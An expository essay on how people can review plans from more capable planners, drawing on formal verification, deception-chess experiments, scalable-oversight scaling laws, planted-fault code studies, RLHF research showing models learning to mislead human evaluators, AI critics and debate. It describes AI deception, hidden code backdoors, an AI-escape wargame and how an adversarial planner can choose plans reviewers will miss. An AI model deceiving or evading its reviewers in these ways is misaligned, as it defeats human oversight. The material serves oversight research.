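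For the mosquito plan, the world model might describe how mosquitoes breed, fly and die. The specification might require less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the drive reaches the mainland within ten years. Reviewers could then ignore the planner's motives, as they can with a Lean proof, and concentrate on checking the model and the specification. They could reuse the model for many plans, which would make careful work on it worthwhile.

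Critics object that the errors would then be in the model and the specification instead. Suppose the model assumed that mosquitoes travel only a few kilometers a day. Huestis and colleagues (2019) caught malaria mosquitoes high above the ground in Mali and estimated that the wind could carry them up to 300 kilometers in a night. Even if the proof based on that model contained no mistake, the wind might still carry mosquitoes with the drive to the mainland.

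A small doubt about the model can matter more than everything the proof establishes. If there is a 5% chance that the model omits an important route, the proof guarantees only that the total risk is below about 5.1%:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

Tightening the proof's bound to one in a million would reduce this only to about 5%. An adversarial planner would make matters worse by searching for plans that look safe because the model leaves something out, just as the SmartVault system could end up choosing the plan with the photograph.

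The proposal is much stronger for things that people have built to follow rules. A computer chip or a medical pump has a limited number of parts, and engineers can measure how closely it matches its model. They can write a useful specification for it, as the hospital could for copying its records. People didn't design the parts of natural systems and don't have a complete list of them. Mathematicians can compare 5,600 lines of definitions about groups with a textbook, and they still haven't finished checking them. Reviewing an ecological model would be harder, because reviewers would have to compare it with the actual ecosystems of West Africa.

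Engineers can reduce the danger by including uncertainty in the model, for instance by requiring the proof to hold for every plausible flight distance up to 300 kilometers. If no island is provably safe under that requirement, ruling out the plan is the right result. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with events and stop the plan when the two diverge. This would work well for the hospital, which can switch an old server back on, but it would be of little use if the first sign of an error was a gene-drive mosquito on the mainland.

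## Chess advice from stronger players, honest and dishonest

Unlike the mosquito plan, a chess plan produces a clear result within hours and can be tested as many times as anyone wants. The best chess programs also plan far better than any person. Computers have worked out perfect play for endings with only a few pieces, so anyone can look up whether a suggested move there wins. In other positions, a strong program's evaluation is a good substitute. Players' ratings measure how much weaker a reviewer is than the planner advising her.

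The standard measure is the *Elo rating*. It predicts a player's average score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A player 400 points behind can expect to score 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so the stronger player can expect to score about ten times as much. The best human players are rated a little above 2,800 and the strongest programs about 3,500. Programs earn their ratings mainly against one another, so the comparison is rough, but a 700-point gap would mean the program scores about 56 times as much.

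Elo ratings predict who will win. They don't show whether the weaker player could follow the stronger one's reasons.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. If people could learn the ideas behind its moves, they could judge its plans. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

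The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for patterns in its internal calculations that were stronger in the preferred lines. Each pattern was a candidate concept. They counted a concept as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that illustrated it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and a test for ideas already present in human games removed 27.1% of the rest.

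Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
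| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows why the moves were hard to find. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Four moves after the bishop's first move, AlphaZero's line gave up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stands better only because Black's pawn has moved one square forward, and would be losing otherwise. A reviewer relying on ordinary principles would probably have rejected the sacrifice, and one who approved it might not have noticed that it depended on the pawn move.

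After the lesson, the grandmasters still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves, even though the researchers had chosen the concepts partly because they were teachable. The gain is also uncertain. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have worked partly by prompting the players to look for odd moves in general.

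The test was harder than review in one way, because the grandmasters had to find each move themselves, while a reviewer would only have to recognize a good move when shown it. The grandmasters appreciated many of the solutions afterward, calling one a "very nice idea which is hard to spot", but they knew the solutions came from AlphaZero. The researchers also counted a move as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's victories show that its judgment is good. In a field where the planner has no such record, the same experiment would measure only how far people had learned to agree with it.

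### Two games with lying advisers

The grandmasters had no reason to think that AlphaZero's solutions were meant to mislead them. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed testing players who do have such a reason. A player would receive advice without knowing whether the program was designed to help her win or make her lose. A program designed to make her lose couldn't suggest obvious blunders, because she would stop following its advice. It would need to suggest moves that look good to a person but turn out badly a few moves later, so it would have to predict how people judge moves in addition to playing chess well.

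In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version with human advisers, after Yudkowsky suggested a similar experiment. A weak player played against a computer while three stronger players gave advice in a group chat. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game. The organizer estimated that the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800–900, the advisers up to 1,500–1,600 and the computer 1,200–1,300. At those ratings, the computer would be expected to outscore Alex by about ten to one, but Alex won. However, he didn't work out who was lying, and gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

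Alex had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers. He recognized many good suggestions that he wouldn't have thought of, and found judging moves much easier than inventing them. This supports Christiano's view of checking. Alex also gave a move extra weight when all three advisers agreed on it, which was sensible because the rules guaranteed that one of them was honest. People who ask several AI systems for advice have no such guarantee.

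The honest adviser also made mistakes. On move 21 he recommended moving the queen to the center. One of the liars, who thought the queen would be safe there, warned that Black might trap it, and Alex chose a quieter move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the liar had accidentally saved Alex from a serious mistake. On move 30 the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position. Everyone was suspicious of a sacrifice, and Alex turned it down.

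That refusal shows how distrust can hurt a player even when her adviser is honest. Miller and colleagues expected that a friendly program would sometimes have to suggest moves that look strong to the player, not just moves that are strong. A player who follows only advice she can verify would not play AlphaZero's queen sacrifice unless she had first learned enough to see why it works.

The player in the second game, Max, was new to chess and sometimes confused by the notation. The advisers, rated about 1,900 on a popular chess site, could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two with him. They argued about general strategy instead, and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions that way. Near the end, a dishonest adviser urged Max to capture a rook. The honest one insisted that this was a terrible mistake, but Max was worried about the clock and took the rook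 immediately. He lost his queen on the next move and went on to lose the game.

Max didn't check the honest adviser's objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a similar problem with language models. A critic helped a weaker judge only when the critic was better at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated its objections as claims to check.

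Afterward, Max was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture was a liar, though perhaps only because of the result. He lost despite correctly identifying a liar, while the other player won despite being wrong about which adviser was honest. Being able to judge the move in time mattered more than knowing who was lying.

There were only two games, and the liars were inexperienced at deception. One had planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could.

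### Choosing a plan that the reviewer will miss

The honest adviser was a fallible planner, and the liars were adversarial planners. A fallible planner doesn't choose where its errors occur, so a reviewer can learn about them by sampling. If a strong program checks 100 of an adviser's past moves, chosen at random, and finds four bad ones, then roughly 4% of the adviser's next moves in similar positions will probably be bad too.

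As with the hospital plan and the storm forecasts, she can learn much less from the same sample if the planner is adversarial. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, most of them poor, and the planner needs only one poor move that looks good to her.

Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten harmful plans, and a planner drafts 20 harmful plans. The chance that she would catch all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one would pass. A planner that can predict her decisions would then submit a plan she would miss.

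The table shows the chance that at least one harmful draft would get past her.

| Harmful plans she catches | 1 draft | 20 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |

These figures assume that her mistakes on different drafts are independent. If all the drafts use the same trick, she may catch every one or miss every one, so extra drafts give the planner little advantage. The planner gains most when the drafts are harmful in many different ways.

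The planner doesn't have to predict her perfectly. Suppose she would miss 10% of drafts, and the planner correctly flags 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the drafts she would catch. If it submits a flagged draft, she will miss it about 47% of the time. Programs can already make such predictions in chess. Miller and colleagues point to a customized version of AlphaZero that had some success in predicting when people would make a serious mistake.

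Reviewers can remove part of this advantage if they, rather than the planner, pick one of the planner's drafts at random. In the example, the chance of a false approval would then fall back to 10%. But this works only if the planner didn't write every draft to get past the reviewers.

### What happens as the gap grows

Elo ratings, which come from chess, offer a way to measure how review changes as planners improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tried to deceive and the other tried to stop it. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for deceiving and one for supervising, and compared these with its general ability as rated on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes.

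The researchers used the ratings to estimate how well supervision would work in stages, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. The process works only if every stage succeeds. The table gives the estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability between the first supervisor and the final system, using the best number of stages for each game.

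| Game | Supervisor's task | Estimated success | As general ability rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the one who is secretly working against them | 13.5% | Both sides improved, supervisors faster |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters stayed about the same |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improved, attackers faster |
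| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in an invented scenario | 9.4% | Supervisors improved, attackers stayed about the same |

Success generally fell further as the gap widened. The 51.7% figure for debate is much higher than the others but barely better than guessing, since a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

In three of the games, supervisors gained more from general ability than deceivers did. Adding stages helped in these games, because the stronger models in the chain were relatively better at supervising. Backdoor Code was the exception, and it seems closest to reviewing a technical plan. But stronger attackers did better there mostly because more of their hidden faults worked. They were no more likely than weaker attackers to get a working fault past the supervisor.

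The results are estimates for stages nobody ran, and they assume that the trends continue beyond the models tested. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and a system that deceives for its own reasons may behave differently. In Wargames, another language model decided who won. The low success rates are therefore a reason to measure how well supervision works before relying on it, but they don't predict how often people would approve a harmful plan.

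### Telling which kind of planner is present

Reviewers would like to know whether a planner is adversarial before relying on it, but good behavior is evidence of honesty only if an adversarial planner would have behaved differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chess adviser is a liar, and that an honest adviser's moves are always sound. If a liar would give bad advice on a fifth of moves, it would have only about a 1% chance of giving 20 sound moves in a row, so after 20 sound moves the chance that the adviser is a liar falls to about 0.1%. If a liar would instead give only sound moves until move 25, the chance after 20 sound moves is still 10%.

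A similar difficulty arose in a review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if its goals were wrong, because it had done poorly in tests of stealth and of situational awareness (its grasp of its own circumstances). Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, replied that the tests couldn't distinguish a model that lacked these abilities from one that had them and didn't use them. Nine of the 11 awareness tests also checked much the same thing, whether the model would realize it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the 11 together provided much less evidence than 11 independent tests would. They add that, in DeepMind's own tests, models could sway people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

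Reviewers can instead measure whether the advice helps, whatever the adviser wants. Miller and colleagues suggest having the player choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep it or switch to the adviser's. A strong program could score both moves. Over many games, this would expose an adviser whose suggestions usually made her position worse, though not one that saved its bad advice for a particular game.

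A liar who waits risks losing the chance to do harm, because the good moves that earn a player's trust may leave her in a position she can win without help, much as Alex's opponent collapsed before the patient liar could act. A planner that must submit many small plans runs the same risk if its reviewers can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. Chess players have less of this protection, because one bad move can throw away the advantage from 30 good ones.

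Sometimes a player should follow advice that is probably dishonest. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of several doors. If there are 100 doors and a 5% chance that the adviser is honest, following the advice gives the player a 5% chance of the prize, compared with 1% if she guesses. A chess player in a hopeless position might also do better to follow the advice, since she will almost certainly lose otherwise. The hospital manager has more to lose than either player if the advice is dishonest, because her old servers still work.

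## People reviewing AI-written code and plans with known faults

The players in the two deception games knew that some of their advisers were lying, but people who review AI-written work usually have no such warning, and most of the faults in it are unintentional. To measure how many of these faults people catch, researchers plant some themselves, because they can count false approvals only if they know where the faults are.

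### Silent faults in code that passed its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to build small features with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed automatic tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent fault, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

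Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with a recorded result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a fault as when they had fixed one.

One task was to add up the charges on a member's account. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. Testing a charge and a refund of the same size would, because the balance should be zero and the faulty code would return the full charge.

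Dissanayake and colleagues went through the logs to find where each unsuccessful review had stopped.

| How the review ended | Faults left in |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| The participant saw output that revealed the fault but didn't recognize it | 5 |
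| The participant recognized the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Most of the people who missed a fault had therefore done some checking, but in 29 of the 43 cases they never tested a particular requirement. When participants produced output that revealed the fault, they recognized it in 30 of 35 cases. This fits Christiano's view that confirming a fault is far easier than finding it. The 35 cases probably overstate how well reviewers in general recognize faults, though, since someone who thinks of the right test is also likely to understand its result.

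More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference overstates the benefit of reviewing for longer. Participants who caught the fault also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart measurements gave no reliable sign of who was reviewing well.

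A recent visible failure may have made people more careful, but the evidence is thin. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people. Across the whole experiment, participants did about equally well whether the silent fault came before the visible one or after it. If the effect is real, people reviewing a reliable planner would rarely benefit from it, because the last plan they saw will nearly always have been a good one.

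Feedback seems to have helped more. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had really worked. Participants then fixed 51% of silent faults, up from 28%. They chose better tests and read the results more accurately in the second half, though they didn't check more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the gain. One participant said that learning of a failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People reviewing real plans get this kind of feedback only if someone discovers the silent faults they missed.

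Results also varied widely between faults, with participants fixing 75% of those in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest one. Suppose five reviewers work independently. If each has a 75% chance of catching a fault, all five will miss it about 0.1% of the time. If each has an 8% chance, all five will miss it about 66% of the time. A company that used the 39% average would expect all five to miss a fault only 8% of the time, which greatly underestimates how often they would miss the faults that are hardest to see.

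### Reviewing the plan before anything happens

A programmer can run code to see what it does, but people often have to judge a plan by reading it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards. The agent wrote step-by-step plans for everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill or booking flights, and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were faulty.

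He and colleagues varied how involved people were in an AI agent's work. Some participants could edit its plan, others could approve or correct each action it proposed, and others could do both or neither. Those who were involved could fix faulty plans and wrong actions, which led to better results. But on some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. It also took more mental effort and left them less confident in their decisions.

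Editing the agent's plan or approving its actions did not make people better at knowing when to trust it. In the study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. The researchers compared these answers with whether the plan and execution were in fact correct. They suspect that plausible-looking plans misled people. Someone could therefore improve a plan by working on it, but their final approval would still be weak evidence that the plan was sound.

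Reviewers might judge better if something made them question the plan first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five office writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and tidied meeting minutes. Three of the five plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so the fault carried over.

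Before giving a verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan. One group chose a step and said what the AI system had assumed in writing it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the list of planted faults. Feedback counted as accurate if it identified the fault in a faulty plan or accepted a sound one.

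The study's two analyses contradict each other. One compares the groups directly, and the other uses a statistical model to adjust for differences between tasks and between participants, such as their experience with AI.

| Group | Order in the direct comparison | Accuracy in the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about assumptions | Most accurate | 33% |
| Both sets of questions | Second | 42% |
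| No questions | Third | 52% |
| Questions about a failed or changed step | Least accurate | 58% |

In the direct comparison, the group given questions about assumptions was the most accurate and approved the fewest faulty plans. In the adjusted model, its odds of an accurate judgment were 0.45 times those of the group given no questions. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two results as consistent and recommend the questions about assumptions, but the groups rank in exactly the opposite order in the two analyses.

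The most likely explanation is that the adjusted model counted wrong judgments as right ones. It also reverses another result, that participants judged the faulty plans less accurately than the sound ones. In one passage, Ghosh and colleagues interpret the model's figures as chances of making a mistake. If they are, accuracy was 67% with the questions about assumptions and 48% without any questions, and the two analyses agree.

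Even then, the evidence that the questions help would be modest. In the direct comparison, the group that considered assumptions was reliably more accurate than the group that considered a failed step, but not reliably more accurate than the group that answered no questions. Participants' opinions were also a poor guide. They rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, but the group that answered both was not the most accurate.

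Of 12 other people interviewed, only four began by reading the plan, while five concentrated on the finished draft. Answering questions about assumptions sent people back to the plan and the original documents, which suggests how such questions could help. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it, but when asked what the plan assumed, noticed that one step relied on information missing from the source document.

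This help depends on someone knowing what the plan assumes. GPT-4o wrote the possible assumptions that participants chose from, and the researchers, who knew the planted faults, could look them over. A question such as "Does this step assume that the documentation covers everything the old servers do?" might have led the hospital manager to the forgotten allergy script. If neither she nor the question writer has thought of that possibility, the questions will direct her attention elsewhere.

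### Training on human approval

In these experiments, the faults stayed the same however well people reviewed them. But developers often train AI systems on people's judgments, and this training can change which faults remain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

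*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests, and the researchers paid more for correct decisions.

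| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Change in false approvals, as a share of wrong answers | Share of people's judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, using ratings of this kind of answer | +6.0 points | +24.1 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Questions, using general ratings of chatbots | +9.4 points | +23.5 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programs, using two simple tests | +14.3 points | +18.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

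After training, the models' answers were correct hardly more often, but people approved them more often. In the first row, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The programming task shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available because they had noticed that people usually judged a program with two or three simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Its programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. On the reading task, the model learned to select or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers.

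The training favored whatever faults reviewers missed, so it made an ordinary fallible system behave somewhat like an adversarial planner, even though nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to insert flaws into code. On their own model, the probe did no better than guessing.

The models were small, and people judged their output in minutes. Companies can now train coding systems against more tests than a person would write in ten minutes, which makes this trick harder. The result matters more for plans, because developers training a system to write good plans often have little to base rewards on except a reviewer's opinion. Labels like those Harris and colleagues tested may reduce the problem, but only where developers know how their evaluators go wrong.

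### AI critics and the faults they miss

Another response is to give reviewers an AI critic that points out possible faults. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring model errors, people preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time, and the critic caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that weren't there. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

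A critic's warning helps only if someone checks it, as the second chess game and the experiment by Elasky and colleagues showed. The critic also has to notice the fault.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, measured how well AI systems review plans for experiments. They took experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and had a model write a second version of each plan with one flaw, such as letting test data leak into training or tuning one method more than its rival. A typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed about 2% of the text. AI systems then had to say which of the two plans was sounder.

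Each system saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and scored only if it was right both times. Guessing would score 25%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Some models' answers depended heavily on the order. Opus 4.6 picked the sound plan in about 66% of single comparisons but was right in both orders only 43% of the time. One model wrote that leaving failures out of a calculation "raises a red flag", then praised the same choice when the plans appeared in the other order.

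Most reviewers have to judge one plan alone, which is harder than choosing between two nearly identical plans. When models scored each plan separately, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest models were right in 86–88% of single direct comparisons, and every model did worse when it scored the plans separately.

The systems often identified the relevant issue but misjudged its importance. They treated extra detail as a sign of rigor, accepted a flawed choice because it was common practice, or repeated the plan's justification for it. People make similar mistakes when they trust a plan because it looks plausible. An AI critic with the same weakness would add little protection, since it would tend to approve plans the person already found convincing.

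On a harder set of 896 pairs, models did better when told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. The programmers in the first study also improved once they had reason to expect a trap. But someone reviewing a real plan doesn't know whether it contains a flaw, and if she tells a critic that it does, the critic may invent one. *Tampered ML* did not measure how often that happens, because one plan in every pair was flawed.

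The scores probably understate the systems' ability on ordinary plans, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a group of models found easy. Some pairs were also debatable. People with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs and, even after seeing the intended flaw, accepted it as real and consequential in only 166. In most of the others, they agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it made it clearly worse. Ebadian and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult pairs in this sample, and they estimate that 86% of the whole set is valid.

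Those disagreements show that a reviewer can't always easily confirm a fault once a critic reports it. For the billing program, one test is enough, because everyone agrees that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out. But whether a change weakens an experiment can be a matter of judgment, and two experts may disagree even after a critic has pointed to the exact sentence.

### How developers supervise agents at work

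Experiments show what people miss when researchers give them something to review. To learn what people do in their own jobs, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used AI agents at work, in July and August 2025 (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent wrote any code. They set limits on what it could do, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work and relied mostly on reviewing the result. One developer working on a large existing system said, "I approve every single line". Others gave the agent much more freedom on prototypes, where mistakes mattered less.

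Agents produce so much code that the developers took shortcuts in reviewing it. Many assumed the agent had done what its plan said, so they reviewed the plan and skipped some of the code. This works only if the agent follows its plan. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, the same mistake that misled several participants in the silent-fault study. Developers also skimmed summaries, and tended to trust the agent most in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

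One developer suggested that people should review the tests very carefully and stop reading the code. The tests would then serve as a specification, much as a theorem does for a mathematician who reads its statement and leaves the proof to a computer. But tests are a much weaker specification than a theorem because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. The training experiment by Wen and colleagues shows what can happen when a system learns to pass the tests its reviewers are likely to use.

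The interviews can't show how often these shortcuts led to mistakes, because the researchers didn't inspect anyone's code. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, and the agents of 2025 could do much less on their own than those of late 2026. Longer tasks would produce more work to review, which would probably make shortcuts more tempting.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also makes people worse at supervising them. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. Agents also request permission frequently, and people who approve one request after another may stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They worry that companies will train new systems on these careless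 approvals. This would resemble the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment, with tired reviewers supplying the ratings.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper without a new experiment, and some of its evidence about AI agents comes from the interviews with the 17 developers. None of these studies tested the same reviewers over months to see whether their ability declined. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the software. The mixed results on questions about assumptions are a reason to test such pauses before relying on them.

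Review is even harder when most plans are good. Suppose 1% of an agent's plans have a serious silent fault, and a reviewer never rejects a sound plan. If she catches 39% of the faulty ones, as the programmers did, about 0.6% of the plans she approves will be faulty. If a long run of good plans makes her less attentive and she catches only 9%, the figure will be about 0.9%, almost the same as with no review. She would have little chance to notice the decline, because 99 in every 100 plans would be sound either way.

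### From planted faults to superhuman planners

The rates in these experiments don't predict how well a hospital or government would review a superhuman planner's work. Most participants were students, online recruits or programmers of average skill. An institution with a lot at stake could hire specialists, and the advanced programmers caught over three times as many silent faults as the beginners. But the reviewer's skill matters relative to the difficulty of the plan. A specialist reviewing a plan that no one can understand is in the same position as a beginner, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident.

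Time is easier to supply, because an institution could spend months on a review that participants had minutes to do. More time would help with faults of this kind, since Wen and colleagues took the correct answers for their reading task from groups of people who had worked without a time limit. It would help less with faults that reviewers wouldn't recognize however long they looked.

Higher stakes should make people try harder, and one programmer admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". But in most cases where participants missed a silent fault, they had done more checking than the study required and hadn't known what to look for. Participants knew they were in a study, though, so they may have been more suspicious than they would be at work.

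The largest difference is that every fault in these experiments was one that some person could find, because a researcher has to understand a fault to plant it. The results show how often people overlook such faults, and that their confidence is a poor sign of whether they have missed one. Nobody can plant a fault that only a superhuman planner would understand, so this method can't measure how often people would miss such faults.

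Researchers can approximate the problem of checking a more capable AI by giving reviewers work that is too hard for them but that the researchers can check. If beginners given an AI critic, better questions or more time caught nearly as many faults as experts, that would be evidence that the same help could let experts review plans from an AI somewhat more capable than themselves. The studies here mostly tested one kind of help at a time, and none brought beginners up to the level of experts. Even if one had, it would still be uncertain whether the help worked for experts, because no one could count the faults they missed the way experts can for beginners.

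## Splitting a long argument into steps a person can check

A person who can't judge a long plan as a whole may still be able to judge each step. *Decomposed review* means splitting a plan, or the argument for it, into parts small enough to check one at a time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an early proposal called *factored cognition*, in which a person breaks a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

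The main drawback is the number of steps to check. If an argument has 10,000 steps and each takes five minutes, one reviewer would need more than 800 hours. *Debate* avoids most of this work by having a second AI system look for the faulty step, so the reviewer only has to check the step in dispute.

### A debate about a long count

Suppose someone asks how many prime numbers there are below 1,024. One AI system, the claimant, answers 173. The correct answer is 172, because the claimant mistakenly counted 1,001 as a prime. A reviewer working alone would have to test about a thousand numbers to find the mistake.

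In a debate about how many primes are in a range, the claimant has to say how many are in each half, and another system, the challenger, says which half's count is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half until only one number is left.

| Disputed range | Claimant's count | Its counts for the two halves | Challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 | 173 | 97 and 76 | Upper half |
| 512–1,023 | 76 | 38 and 38 | Upper half |
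| 768–1,023 | 38 | 19 and 19 | Upper half |
| 896–1,023 | 19 | 8 and 11 | Upper half |
| 960–1,023 | 11 | 5 and 6 | Upper half |
| 992–1,023 | 6 | 2 and 4 | Lower half |
| 992–1,007 | 2 | 1 and 1 | Upper half |
| 1,000–1,007 | 1 | 1 and 0 | Lower half |
| 1,000–1,003 | 1 | 1 and 0 | Lower half |
| 1,000–1,001 | 1 | 0 and 1 | Upper half |

The reviewer checks ten additions, then divides 1,001 by 7 and gets exactly 143, so 1,001 isn't prime and the claimant loses. If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong too, so an honest challenger always has something to dispute. If the claimant had given the correct answer, 172, with every subtotal correct, the challenger would have lost wherever it objected. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a count of the primes below a billion would take about 30 rounds.

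### What debate can do in theory

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a safety method called debate, which trains AI systems to argue against each other in front of a person who picks the winner. The method relies on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

They also proved that a judge who watches a debate between perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, which includes who can force a win in a long game. A judge of the same ability who can only check a finished answer can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a sudoku solution is right.

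A novice at Go can't tell whether an opening move is good, because that depends on a huge number of possible continuations. But the novice can watch two very strong players finish the game and count the score. The loser would have played a better reply if there had been one, so this one game is evidence about the continuations that weren't played. A debate works similarly, following one line of argument out of all the possible ones.

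The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the final step. Irving and colleagues doubted that people would be so reliable. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. A debate about a proof thousands of pages long might also end with the question of whether one statement follows from three others, all containing words the judge doesn't know. The judge could still get this right, because the challenger has to name the *first* mistake and can't switch to another when its objection fails. But Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this.

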